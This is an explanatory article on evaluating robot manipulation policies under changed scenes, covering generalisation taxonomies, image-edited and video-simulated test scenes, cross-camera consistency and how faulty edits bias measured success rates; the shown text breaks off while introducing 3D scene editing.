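# Stress-testing robot policies with generated scenes: visual, semantic and safety-critical changes

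## Robot policies, changed scenes and the case for generated tests

A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images, the robot's own state and often a written instruction into movements. Stress-testing a policy means running it, on the robot or a stand-in, in scenes that differ from those it learned from, and counting how often it still completes the task. For years engineers either staged such scenes by hand or built them in a physics simulator. Since 2025 they have also used generative image editors, which alter a photograph of the robot's table on request, and generative video models, which predict what the cameras would record as the arms move.

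### How demonstrations become a policy

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study on the two-armed research robot ALOHA 2, includes the instruction "put banana in bowl with handover". The robot works at a table, where one gripper has to pick up the banana and pass it to the other, which drops it in the bowl. It has cameras overhead, at the side and on each wrist. A policy for such a robot typically receives the current images, joint and gripper readings, and the instruction, and returns the next few movements.

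A robot policy can be learned from demonstrations instead of written as rules. An operator steers the robot's arms through a task by remote control, many times over, while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Each moment of a recording pairs an observation with an action, and imitation learning fits a neural network to those pairs. In its simplest form this is supervised regression, as Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Diffusion Policy*. But people do the same task in different ways. To push a block from behind, for example, a gripper can go round it on the left or on the right, and the demonstrations may contain both. A regression that has to settle on one answer can end up near the average of the two paths, which runs straight into the block.

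A diffusion policy, the kind that Chi and colleagues introduced, gets round this by producing actions the way image generators produce pictures. During training, the computer takes a demonstrated sequence of actions $A_t^0$, adds random noise $\varepsilon^k$ at a randomly chosen level $k$, and adjusts a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the observation $O_t$:

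$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}\big(\varepsilon^k,\ \varepsilon_\theta(O_t,\ A_t^0 + \varepsilon^k,\ k)\big)$$

At run time the policy starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise step by step until a clean sequence of movements remains. Depending on the starting noise, it can take the left-hand or the right-hand route, and it then keeps to that route. Ten steps took about a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card, which is fast enough to control a real arm.

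A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that has already learned to relate pictures to text and is then trained on robot demonstrations to output actions. The VLAs in the banana study learned from twelve months of remote-controlled work by a fleet of ALOHA 2 robots. They output fifty commands at a time, which cover one second of movement. Some VLAs generate their actions by a process close to diffusion, so the two labels overlap.

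A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. Its initial condition is everything in place when it begins: the banana, the bowl and their positions, the tablecloth, the light, any people nearby, the pose of the arms and the instruction. The success rate is the share of rollouts that end with the banana in the bowl. A rollout runs in a closed loop. The policy takes in images, moves the arms a little and takes in new images, so every action changes the next input. Small errors can therefore compound. If the gripper lands a centimetre off, the next image is slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, which makes the next movement slightly worse and the image after that even less familiar.

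### What a changed scene does to it

A scene like those in the training data is a nominal scene. Put a red cloth under the banana and the conditions of testing no longer match those of training; this mismatch is a distribution shift, and roboticists call the new scene out-of-distribution. Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, write the simplest case as

$$p(x_{\text{test}}) \neq p(x_{\text{train}}), \qquad p(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{test}}) = p(y_{\text{train}} \mid x_{\text{train}})$$

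where $x$ is the observation and $y$ the action. The images have changed, but the right response to an image has not. A banana on a red cloth calls for the same grasp as before, which is why a miss counts against the policy.

It is hard to guess which changes will make a robot policy fail. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion policy for picking and placing objects, trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations with varied objects, positions and clutter. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut its success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference, the opposite of what one might expect.

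Newer policies still have this problem. *XPolicyLab* (Chen, Chen, Nian and colleagues, 2026) includes an August 2026 leaderboard for RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of fifty two-armed tasks with a clean setting and a randomised one. FastWAM leads in the clean setting, where it succeeds in 77.8% of rollouts, but it succeeds in only 1.9% of randomised ones. The VLA π0.5 ranks third in the clean setting with 70.7% and succeeds in 46.0% of randomised rollouts. Anyone choosing between the two on clean scores would pick FastWAM, which almost always fails under randomisation. The single randomised score also doesn't show which kind of change caused the failures. To find out, testers have to vary one kind of change at a time, and each kind is an axis of generalisation.

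### Why the real robot cannot cover the changes

Suppose a laboratory wants to test the banana robot along seven axes, say tablecloth, lighting, clutter, object identity, table height, camera position and the wording of the instruction. It tries five levels of each, on five tasks, with 50 trials of every combination of level and task:

$$7 \times 5 \times 5 \times 50 = 8{,}750 \text{ rollouts}$$

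At two minutes per rollout, including resetting the scene, that comes to about 292 hours, or more than seven working weeks, for one policy. Each new version of the policy needs the full set of rollouts again. The numbers are illustrative, but halving the time per trial still leaves 146 hours. This plan also changes only one axis at a time, and crossing all seven would give $5^7 = 78{,}125$ scenes per task and nearly twenty million rollouts. *R2S-Eval* (2026) found that operator time grew roughly in proportion to the number of tasks or trials, so larger plans don't reduce the time per trial.

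Even fifty trials per cell leave wide uncertainty about a policy's success rate. In a blog post on its simulation benchmark RoboLab, NVIDIA calculates that a 90% success rate over 70 rollouts has a 95% confidence interval from 80.5% to 95.9%, and that narrowing the interval to about two points either side takes 1,030 rollouts. By the same formula, 45 successes in 50 give an interval from 78% to 97%, and nine in ten give one from 56% to nearly 100%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) run ten trials on each of the 18 real-world tasks in *RoboDojo*. They attribute the small size of the real-robot suite to hardware cost, execution time, the labour of resetting scenes, and safety.

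Several groups are trying to reduce the effort that real trials take. RoboArena spreads trials across many laboratories, which raises throughput but, as *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) notes, doesn't reduce the effort per rollout. AutoEval replaces the operator with a reset routine and a success detector that it learns anew for each task, which is practical because its tasks have a single step. On the low-cost arms of *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), resetting the scene remains the main manual job. *ScaleEvals* (2026) removes the reset and lets the robot keep playing with five to seven objects inside acrylic barriers. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reduces the number of trials instead, choosing the most informative camera angles, table heights and object positions within a limit of 100 trials. These methods would all reduce the 292 hours, but someone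 would still have to raise the table, change the cloth and stand next to the robot.

Some scenes are too dangerous to stage. Choromanski and colleagues give the examples of sharp objects near a computer screen, plastic near a hot stove and broken glass on the floor. If a test puts a real hand beside the object the robot is about to grab, the fault it is meant to expose can injure someone. Props allow limited testing, but a rubber blade and a dummy hand don't look quite like the real ones, and a policy that works from images may respond to the difference.

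### Three substitutes for the robot

A physics simulator computes motion from explicit equations and renders the camera views. An edited scene is a real camera image that a generative model has altered to show a different initial condition. A tester can use the edited image alone to estimate how the policy would perform, without running a simulation. A video world model predicts the next camera images from past images and the robot's actions.

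| Substitute | What it needs | What it delivers | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | A 3D model, mass and friction for each object; a tuned model of the arm; matching colours and backgrounds | Complete closed-loop rollouts | Cloth, liquids and people; images that differ from real camera images; set-up that can take months |
| Edited image without simulation | Ordinary camera images, a sentence describing the change, access to the policy | A predicted success rate | Shows no motion or contact, so an error that arises halfway through the task stays invisible |
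| Video world model | A large pretrained video model, robot recordings for further training, heavy computing | Complete closed-loop rollouts, as video | Contact with small objects; objects that appear from nowhere; short episodes |

The main trade-off between simulators and video models is between physics and appearance. A simulator guarantees that a dropped banana falls, but somebody has to model the banana first, and the policy may fail because the rendering looks unrealistic. Photorealistic reconstruction from real photographs reduces the rendering problem, but NVIDIA says the set-up takes more than an hour for some scenes. *Robotic Video World Models*, a survey by Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), explains that simulators also simplify physical laws to keep the computation feasible, which causes the most trouble with soft objects. Video models can render a plush toy or a human hand that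 nobody has modelled, but nothing in them enforces the laws of motion. In one generated clip from the banana study's simulator, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Those rollouts also lasted eight seconds, which is enough for a short pick-and-place task but far too little for clearing a table.

### From scripted changes to generated ones

The first systematic tests ran in simulators. THE COLOSSEUM, from February 2024, took 20 tasks from an existing simulated benchmark and scripted changes along 14 axes, including object colour, lighting, friction and camera pose. It trained policies on 100 unaltered demonstrations per task, then tested them under each change. The success rates of five leading models fell by 30–50% depending on the axis, and by more than 75% when several changes were combined. Adding objects to the table, changing the target object's colour and changing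 the lighting lowered success the most. Pumacay and colleagues then rebuilt four tasks with 3D-printed objects around a real arm, and the simulated results correlated with the real ones at $R^2 = 0.614$, which is decent agreement but leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. The simulated policies had also learned from simulated images, so the comparison is better evidence about training methods than about particular trained policies, and the simulated scores can't be used to certify a policy that learned from real images.

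Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, took up that second problem a few months later with SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real data. To close the control gap between simulation and reality, they replayed recorded commands in the simulator and tuned the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm traced the recorded path. To close the visual gap, they pasted the simulated arm and objects over a photograph of the real background and projected real textures onto the models. One policy, Octo-Base, scored 0% with the untuned simulated arm and 29.3% after they corrected the arm's colours.

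With both gaps reduced, simulated and real success rates for six policies on one robot's tasks had an average correlation of 0.924. Changing the scenes also had similar effects in SIMPLER and on the real robot. New patterned table surfaces lowered success by 25% on the real robot and 24% in simulation, while new plain colours lowered it by 4% and 2%. Li and colleagues aim only to preserve the ranking of policies, not their exact scores. Their method covers mostly rigid objects and fixed cameras, and people still have to collect the object models and assemble the scenes by hand. Each finished environment runs about seven times faster than the robot, so this labour is much more worthwhile for testing many policies in the same few scenes than for trying hundreds of different scenes. Not every simulator should be expected to achieve such a high correlation. *XPolicyLab* reports that real-world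 rankings only partly follow the simulated ones on the RoboDojo leaderboards, whose simulated and real tasks differ by design.

Generative models removed much of the work of building test scenes. In February 2025 Majumdar and colleagues edited real camera images from written prompts and predicted a policy's success rate from the edited images, without simulation. In December 2025 the banana study used an edited image as the first frame for a version of Veo, Google's video generator, and ran the policy inside the resulting video. One edit added a pink brush to the scene and the instruction was changed to match, but the policy still reached for the banana.

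To run a stress test with these tools, the tester first chooses which axes to vary and at what levels, then generates the altered scenes and discards faulty edits. The tester next predicts how the policy will perform, either from the edited images alone or from rollouts in a simulator or video world model, and checks a sample of those predictions against the real robot. To test safety, the tester also builds or searches for starting scenes that contain a hazard, and runs the policy in them before anyone stands within the robot's reach.

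## Choosing which changes to test

A red tablecloth and a raised table both change what the camera records, but only the raised table requires a different movement to reach the same object. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) uses that difference to sort the changes a tester might try. Its scheme, ★-Gen, also makes it easier to notice which kinds of change a test has left out.

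### How ★-Gen sorts a change

★-Gen starts from a base task $\tau$, which consists of a range of starting scenes, an instruction $l$ and a rule for deciding success. A perturbation is a single alteration that turns $\tau$ into a new task $\tau'$. It may change the first camera image $o_0$, the instruction, or the movements of an expert policy $\pi_E$, meaning one that completes the task:

$$
\begin{aligned}
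\text{visual:}\quad & p_{\tau'}(o_0) \neq p_{\tau}(o_0)\\
\text{semantic:}\quad & l_{\tau'} \neq l_{\tau}\\
\text{behavioural:}\quad & \pi_E \text{ has to act differently in } \tau'
\end{aligned}
$$

A change can meet one, two or all three of these conditions, so there are seven possible categories. Each category contains axes, and each axis contains factors. Dimming a lamp and turning it red are two perturbations of one factor, lighting. Lighting, blur and contrast together form the axis Image Augmentations, which belongs to the visual category. Gao and colleagues list 22 axes. They consider the seven categories complete for a policy that works from images and instructions, but concede that the grouping into axes is subjective.

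| Category | A change to "put carrot on plate" | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | An orange plate replaces the usual one | Only the image |
| Semantic | "Put the orange object on the plate" | Only the wording |
| Behavioural | A much heavier carrot that looks the same | Only the grip and lift |
| Visual + behavioural | A baby carrot | The image and the grasp |
| Semantic + behavioural | "Put carrot in sink" | The wording and the destination |
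| Visual + semantic | A purple carrot, where the instruction used to say "orange carrot" | The image and the wording |
| All three | A ball replaces the carrot: "put ball on plate" | The image, the wording and the grasp |

Gao and colleagues tested five of these on a real robot. They didn't test the heavy carrot or the purple carrot, which are included here to illustrate their definitions.

A change often falls under two headings because it affects both what the policy sees and how the robot must move. A baby carrot, for example, looks smaller than a regular one and also requires the gripper to close further and land more precisely. The category can also depend on the instruction's wording. Swapping a purple cup for a blue one changes only the image if the instruction is "pick up the cup", but "pick up the purple cup" would need rewriting.

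Whether a change is visual or behavioural can also depend on what counts as success. In the tests by Majumdar and colleagues, the person beside the table was a visual change, since the right way to grasp the object stayed the same. If success also required the arm to keep its distance from people, the same person would alter the required movement. Their change of table height, which reduced performance far more, was both visual and behavioural. But the category doesn't determine how much performance drops. When Gao and colleagues raised the robot relative to the sink, their version of the VLA π0 still succeeded in all ten of its carrot and knife trials.

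### When a new object needs a new grasp

Changing an object can make a task much harder for a policy. Gao and colleagues tested seven versions of three VLAs, with five trials per version in each condition. The policies succeeded in 28 of 35 trials with the usual carrot and in 17 with an orange plate. They succeeded in only 2 with a baby carrot, although the instruction was still "put carrot on plate".

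A policy can recognise a baby carrot and still close its gripper too high or slightly to one side, because it learned to pick up larger ones. The success rate doesn't show whether recognition or grasping failed. A tester can distinguish them by changing the object's colour and shape separately and watching where the gripper goes. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the new objects included a teacup, a brush with a handle and a zipped pouch, each of which differed from the original in appearance, name and grasp at once. In many failures the policy moved towards a more familiar object, as it did with the pink brush, so it had gone wrong before the new grasp mattered.

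Changing an object can also make the task easier. In *Colosseum V2*, a simulated benchmark of 28 tasks, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that enlarging the object had a neutral or positive effect on success. A bigger banana, for example, is easier to scoop up. Tests of grasping should therefore include both larger and smaller objects.

### Four lists compared

Studies have tested quite different sets of changes. The Veo study used four axes, and RoboART, the red-teaming method of Majumdar and colleagues, used twelve factors. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied seven factors to a simulated benchmark of household tasks, and Colosseum V2 has nineteen.

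| List | What it varies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | Background (red, green or blue cloth); a small soft toy (3–4 inches); a large soft toy (10–12 inches); the object to handle | Lighting, camera position, table height |
| RoboART (Majumdar and colleagues) | Three colours of light; three table colours; two bins, a laptop and a candle; a nearby person; table height | New target objects, camera position, instructions |
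| LIBERO-Plus (Fei and colleagues) | Object layout; camera; the arm's starting pose; instruction; light; background; sensor noise | New or resized target objects, people, table height |
| Colosseum V2 (Morgan and colleagues) | Eleven visual changes; four changes to the instruction; three to object size or position; one condition that combines them all | New kinds of target object, people, table height, sensor noise |

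None of the four varies an object's weight or friction independently of its appearance.

The number of factors in a test is a poor measure of how many kinds of change it covers. RoboART's twelve factors fall on roughly three of ★-Gen's 22 axes, because the table colours, the four added objects and the person all count as changes to the visual scene. The Veo study's four factors fall on two. ★-Gen also has a gap, since none of its axes obviously covers the arm's starting pose, which Fei and colleagues vary by shifting the joint angles.

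Changes to the instruction need particular care. The Veo study tested rephrasings, typing errors, Spanish, and more or less detailed wording, but only in nominal scenes, so its results don't cover cases where both the wording and the scene are new. Colosseum V2 includes a paraphrase, an instruction from another task, random English words and no instruction at all. The last three are controls, because a policy that does just as well without an instruction is probably ignoring instructions. Fei and colleagues suspected several VLAs of this too. Gao and colleagues guarded against it by starting the carrot task and the knife task from the same scene, so that only the instruction indicated which object to pick up.

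Omitting an axis matters less if policies that do well on a related axis also do well on the omitted one. Gao and colleagues measured this and found an average correlation between axes of 0.84 within the visual category and −0.07 within the semantic category. If those figures hold, one or two visual axes could stand in for the others, but a policy's results on rephrased instructions would reveal almost nothing about how well it understands object properties. However, their main comparison had only three models, and a high correlation over so few can easily arise by chance.

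### One change at a time, or several

★-Gen tests one change at a time, which shows how each change affects the policy. In a real workplace, several things usually change at once, so testers also need to know whether single-change results predict how the policy performs under combined changes.

Fei and colleagues tested this in simulation with OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, over 2,000 trials per condition. It succeeded in 85.75% of trials with a changed background, 57.30% with a changed camera and 37.70% with both. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. If each change removed the same share of successes whether or not the other was present, the expected result would be

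$$s_{11} = \frac{s_{10}\, s_{01}}{s_{00}} = \frac{0.8575 \times 0.5730}{0.971} \approx 0.51$$

taking the policy's 97.1% on the original benchmark as $s_{00}$. The real figure is about 13 points lower. Fei and colleagues express the shortfall as a covariance among successful trials. With $S$ as the sum of the four rates, their measure simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{00}\,s_{11} - s_{10}\,s_{01}}{S^2}$$

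which is negative exactly when the pair does worse than the multiplication rule predicts. It was negative for all fifteen pairs they tried, and in twelve of them the interaction was statistically significant at the 5% level. Single-change tests therefore flattered this policy, at least in simulation.

Tests with only a few trials can't detect such effects. In Gao and colleagues' real-robot tests, one version of OpenVLA failed all five knife trials with the shorter table, then succeeded in two of five when the researchers also moved the knife. The second change may have offset the first, but with five trials per condition, chance would explain the difference just as well.

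Testing every pair of changes soon requires many tests. Seven factors make 21 pairs and twelve make 66, and testing several levels of each factor adds more. Colosseum V2's combined condition avoids this by applying its changes together, but a failure there doesn't show the cause. A sensible compromise is to test each change alone and then add the pairs likely to occur together, such as evening light and a cluttered table.

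### Mild levels and extreme ones

A tester also has to decide how large to make each change. Fei and colleagues moved the camera back to between 1.01 and 2 times its original distance and turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. Testing a range like this can locate the failure boundary, the point at which a small further change turns success into failure. RoboART raised the table by only one amount, which can't locate that boundary. Its result shows that a few centimetres are too many for that policy, but not whether one centimetre would be.

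LIBERO-Plus also sorts its test cases into five difficulty levels, based on how four VLAs performed on them rather than on the physical size of the change. Level 1 holds the cases that all four solved, and level 5 those that none did. This works well for comparing models, but the levels depend on which four were used, and a level-5 case may be impossible for any policy. Fei and colleagues also discarded cases that nearly every baseline model solved, which cut 14,000 candidates to 10,030. The resulting scores are useful for ranking policies, but they don't estimate the success rate a user would see.

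Extreme levels are still useful for diagnosis. Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera, which no user would do, to test how well a policy worked with only the wrist camera.

### Likely changes and damaging ones

Majumdar and colleagues advise choosing factors by what the robot may plausibly meet where it will work. A site survey can then turn the results into a forecast. If condition $f$ makes up a share $w_f$ of the working day and the policy succeeds at rate $R_f$ in it, overall success is

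$$\bar{R} = \sum_f w_f R_f$$

The policy succeeded 65% of the time at the usual table height and 10% of the time at the changed one. It would therefore succeed about 59.5% of the time in a workshop where one table in ten has the changed height, and 37.5% of the time in one where half do.

Conditions at the site can also be a reason to leave an axis out. Gao and colleagues suggest that instruction wording matters less if another program sends the policy a fixed set of commands. Few kitchens have pure blue light, so a failure under it hardly affects the forecast. Engineers may still learn from that failure that the policy depends on colour, and what training data to collect next.

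Choosing changes to break the policy serves that second purpose and suits rare but serious events, including hazards. The resulting failure rate depends on how hard the tester searched for failures, so testers should not report it as the policy's failure rate in use. Majumdar and colleagues suggest searching in rounds, adding factors similar to those that already look harmful.

People who choose changes by hand tend to pick ones they already have in mind. To reduce that bias and the work of choosing, Gao and colleagues built a demonstration in which a vision-language model proposes the changes. The model receives a photograph of the scene, the robot's instruction and an axis (a type of change), and returns new instructions or written prompts for an image editor. For the New Object axis, the model must replace exactly one object involved in the task. Gao and colleagues call the demonstration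 a preliminary step, and they still chose the changes in their own benchmark by hand.

### What an image edit cannot show

An empty opaque bottle and a full one can look identical, but the full one needs a firmer grip and may slip. An image editor can't create this difference because there is nothing visible to change. Weight, friction and fragility are hidden factors like this, and they make up ★-Gen's purely behavioural category.

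They also reverse the simplest kind of distribution shift, because the images stay the same and the right response changes:

$$p(x_{\text{test}}) = p(x_{\text{train}}), \qquad p(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{test}}) \neq p(y_{\text{train}} \mid x_{\text{train}})$$

The first image doesn't show which bottle is in the scene, so a policy can only grip firmly enough for both or react once the bottle starts to slide. A test of hidden factors therefore has to continue through the lift. Judging the first image alone will miss the problem, as Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge for RoboART. A video world model doesn't solve this by itself, because its starting image is also the same for both bottles.

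Majumdar and colleagues point to physics simulation instead, where a tester can set weight and friction directly. However, Morgan and colleagues say their rigid-body simulator doesn't capture uncertain friction, objects that give under pressure, or contacts that alternately stick and slide. For a wet glass or a soft fruit, it is more reliable to test a real robot on look-alike objects, such as identical bottles filled to different levels or the same cup dry and then wet.

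## Editing a real scene into a test scene

A photograph taken at the start of an episode already shows the real table, the real lighting and the arms in their starting pose, so an image editor only has to make the change being tested. The first frame is the easiest to edit because a new object in a later frame would also have to fit everything the arms had done by then.

### Prompts, candidates and a critic

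For RoboART, Majumdar and colleagues took first frames from nominal episodes they had kept out of the policy's training, and made 100 edited observations for each of their twelve factors. The robot had an overhead camera and one on its left wrist. The researchers used Imagen 3, a Google image generator, to edit each camera's image separately, based on a written prompt.

Most of the wording in these prompts concerns what should stay the same. To add a candle, Majumdar and colleagues asked for one about as large as the objects on the mat, told the editor not to cover any of them, and repeated at the end that it should add nothing else. Coloured light needed a different prompt for each camera because Imagen had to tint only the lower half of the overhead picture but all of the wrist picture.

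To imitate a change in table height, which was one of their most damaging changes, they prompted Imagen to recolour the mat and then enlarged the part of the picture that contained the table. This was one of their crudest imitations, because enlarging the picture makes the table look closer but, unlike raising a real table, doesn't change the angle from which the camera views each object.

An image generator starts from random noise, so the same prompt can produce both good and bad edits. RoboART generates four candidates and passes them, with the original, to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model that acts as a critic. The critic outputs its reasoning, whether any candidate matches the requested edit and, if so, which is best. If none matches, RoboART drops that observation. Majumdar and colleagues found that the critic needed only a short instruction, such as a request to change the mat's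 colour, and that it could reject many acceptable edits when given the full prompt. But the short instruction does not state that the other objects must stay unchanged.

If each candidate had an independent chance $p$ of being acceptable, at least one of four would be acceptable with probability

$$1-(1-p)^4$$

which is 94% for $p = 0.5$ and 59% for $p = 0.2$. Candidates made from the same picture and prompt tend to share faults, so the real gain is probably smaller. The critic also makes mistakes, and these matter most for difficult edits. Suppose it accepts 90% of good images and 10% of bad ones. If half of the images are good, 90% of those it accepts are good, but if only a fifth are good, that falls to 69%. Checking by hand is therefore most worthwhile for the kinds of edit that the critic rejects most often.

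### Adding a pink brush beside the banana

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the researchers edited only the overhead picture, using Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google image editor also known as Nano Banana. A suitable prompt for adding the pink brush to the banana task, written here as an illustration, would be:

> Put a pink plastic brush, about 20 cm long, on the empty part of the table beside the banana. Its shadow should fall the same way as the banana's. Leave the banana, the bowl, both arms and the background untouched.

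Suppose a tester generates four candidates, as in RoboART. In the first, the brush has replaced the banana. In the second, the brush is already in the bowl, and in the third, it is as long as the robot's forearm. The tester accepts the fourth, which shows a brush of the right size on the empty part of the table, with everything else unchanged.

The candidate without a banana, which may also look like a reasonable test, would have hidden the most informative failure, in which the policy reached for the banana instead.

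The tester then changes the instruction to "put pink brush in bowl with handover". With the old instruction, the brush would only be a distractor and the result would count toward a different axis. Finally, a version of Veo 2 fine-tuned for this purpose generates the side view and both wrist views from the edited overhead picture. The simulated rollout starts from these four pictures.

| Step | RoboART | Veo system |
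|---|---|---|
| Pictures edited | Overhead and wrist, separately | Overhead only |
| Editor | Imagen 3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
| Critic | Gemini 1.5 Pro chooses from four candidates or rejects all | Only for scenes that contain a hazard |
| Other camera views | A separate edit for each | Fine-tuned Veo 2 generates three |
| Instruction | Same target as before | Rewritten if the target changes |
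| Use of the result | Predicting success without a rollout | Starting a rollout in a video world model |

### Why separately edited views disagree

A real brush is in one place, and that place determines where it appears in every camera's picture. For a point $X$ on the brush, camera $i$ records it at pixel

$$u_i = \pi\big(K_i(R_i X + t_i)\big)$$

where $R_i$ and $t_i$ describe the camera's orientation and position, $K_i$ describes its lens, and $\pi$ divides by the distance from the camera. An editor that receives only the wrist picture has no information about the $X$ implied by the edited overhead picture. It may put the brush somewhere else, or give it a longer handle. Each picture can look convincing although no real brush could produce both. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this fault in their own edits, where an added object has inconsistent geometry in the overhead and wrist views.

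Even a modest disagreement can spoil a grasp. For a camera looking straight down from height $Z$, with focal length $f$ in pixels, a shift of $\Delta u$ pixels corresponds to a distance on the table of

$$\Delta x = \frac{Z\,\Delta u}{f}$$

At a height of 20 cm and a focal length of 500 pixels, a 100-pixel error corresponds to 4 cm, enough to miss a brush handle.

Wrist cameras are especially useful during the last few centimetres of a grasp, when the arm may block the overhead view. If each camera's image is edited separately, the same brush can appear in different places in two views, which doesn't happen in the real recordings used to train the policy. If the policy then fails, the tester can't tell whether the brush or the mismatch caused the failure. The mismatch can also distort comparisons between policies, since one that makes little use of its wrist cameras may do better for that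 reason alone. Separate edits cause less trouble when the change is a plain red cloth, although the two images may still show different reds.

RoboART's critic can't detect such contradictions because it compares each edited picture only with its own original. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) also edits each camera's picture separately, to depict faults such as an empty grasp, but it gives each camera its own geometric instructions. Edits to the wrist camera's picture may change only the gripper, the target and the area next to them, and must not copy geometry from the head camera. This should reduce contradictions, but written instructions don't calculate where an object should appear in each view.

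Editing several views together helps when the cameras are close. *View-Consistent 3D Scene Editing via Dual-Path Structural Correspondence and Semantic Continuity* (2026) describes joining two nearby views into one picture and editing them together, which can give locally consistent results. Some pairs still come out wrong, so the paper filters the pairs by comparing image features between the original and the edit, and between the two edited views. However, the consistency doesn't extend to a whole sequence of views, and an overhead camera and a wrist camera are rarely close together.

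### Generating the other views from one edit

The Veo system generates all three new views from the same overhead picture, so it doesn't make a separate decision about the brush for each camera. However, it has only learned to make the views agree, and nothing enforces the projection equation. The overhead picture doesn't show the underside of the brush and gives little information about its height, so Veo 2 has to fill in both.

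The banana and the bowl are also synthetic in the three new views, even though the edit changed neither. A useful control is to pass an unedited overhead picture through the same process. If the policy does worse with those views than with the real ones, the synthesis, not the brush, is responsible for the drop.

Wrist views remain difficult for newer models. *ViewDreamer* (2026), a multi-camera world model, has trouble keeping them consistent because wrist cameras move quickly. Checking the views automatically is also difficult. *DepthWorld* (2026) tested several standard tools for finding the same point in two images. All returned too few reliable matches, particularly between wrist and external cameras, because the viewpoints differed too much and many surfaces had little texture.

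*Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) replaces a scene's background and uses measured geometry to keep the new one consistent across cameras. An image generator produces one top-down picture of the new work surface, or six pictures of the new surroundings. A renderer then projects the surface picture onto the measured table plane and draws it from each wrist camera's recorded position. Masks preserve the original pixels of the robot and the task objects. Tandon and colleagues built the method for training data. It processed 30 minutes of four-camera recordings in 0.47 hours, compared with 8.14 hours for a system that edits each frame.

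A stress test that edits only the first frame doesn't much need that speed, but it would benefit from the consistency. The method suits a new tablecloth, which is nearly flat. A brush has height, so a picture of one projected onto the table would look wrong from the wrist camera. The masks also prevent the method from changing the target object.

### How a faulty edit distorts the success rate

A picture can follow its prompt and still make a poor test. The table lists what to check before accepting a scene, with the brush as the example target.

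| Check | Example of a fault | Effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the intended thing changed | The banana disappears | Too high if the policy would have gone for the banana |
| The target is visible and within reach | The brush lies behind the bowl or beyond the arms | Too low, since failure may be unavoidable |
| Sizes are plausible | The handle is too thick for the gripper, or unusually easy to hold | Too low or too high |
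| Light and shadows fit | The table turns blue but the shadows stay as they were | Too low if the odd picture confuses the policy; too high if real shadows would have |
| The task is still feasible and unfinished | The brush starts in the bowl, or there are two pink brushes | Too high if the task already counts as done; unclear if the instruction is ambiguous |

The shadow fault comes from RoboART, whose lighting edits didn't alter the objects' shadows as real coloured light does.

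If a share $q$ of the accepted scenes is faulty, and the policy succeeds at rate $s$ in valid scenes and $s_b$ in faulty ones, the measured rate is

$$\hat{s} = (1-q)\,s + q\,s_b$$

Suppose a policy's true success rate on correctly edited scenes is 60%. If 15% of the test scenes are impossible, the measured rate is 51%. If the editor instead left 15% of the scenes unchanged, and the policy succeeds in 90% of nominal scenes, the measured rate is 64.5%. If each fault affects a separate 15% of the scenes, the measured rate is 55.5%. The two errors can partly cancel out, so a believable average doesn't prove that the scenes are sound.

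Rejecting bad edits can itself bias the results. If the editor fails mostly on cluttered tables, the accepted scenes will be unusually tidy and the policy will probably look better than it is. Testers can guard against this by reporting how many scenes they rejected for each axis and by measuring nominal success on only the original scenes whose edits were accepted.

Size and reach are easier to check if the object's position is known before the image is edited. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) describes placing simulated objects at random poses, pasting them onto real backgrounds, and then making the result photorealistic with Nano Banana 2 and reference photographs of the real objects. A computer can check the simulated coordinates against the arm's reach, but someone still has to check that the final edit didn't move or resize anything.

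### Which measures of edit quality matter

Research on ordinary image editing already has measures for some of these checks. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) scores how well a picture matches its prompt and, separately, how much has changed outside the area meant for editing. It scores that change with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. A lower score is normally better, but a brush should cast a shadow, which may fall outside the editing area, so a perfect score could mean that the shadow is missing.

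*Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) studied goal images, which show a robot policy how the scene should look once the task is complete. The study kept each policy fixed, varied the image generator and rated the images on 15 dimensions. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, choosing the right object to move had rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.95 with success for two policies, while photorealism had only 0.25 and 0.07. On a SIMPLER benchmark, the corresponding correlations were 0.85 and 0.02. These comparisons covered only eight or nine generators, but the gap is large.

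These results are a good reason not to choose an editor by how realistic its pictures look, but they don't show that realism is unimportant in a test scene. A strange texture could affect a policy more in a test image than in a goal image, because the policy treats the test image as the current state of the table and the goal image as something to aim for. Test edits also shouldn't be judged by how often the policy succeeds, because an edit that makes the task too easy would score well. A good test edit should produce the same success rate as the real scene it imitates. The Veo researchers could check this because they rebuilt their edited scenes with real objects, as closely as they could.

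### Editing the scene in 3D

Majumdar and colleagues suggest editing a 3D model of the scene instead of separate pictures. One such model is a Gaussian splat, a cloud of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs that a computer fits to images of a place. To render a pixel, the computer combines the blobs along its line of sight, from nearest to farthest:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

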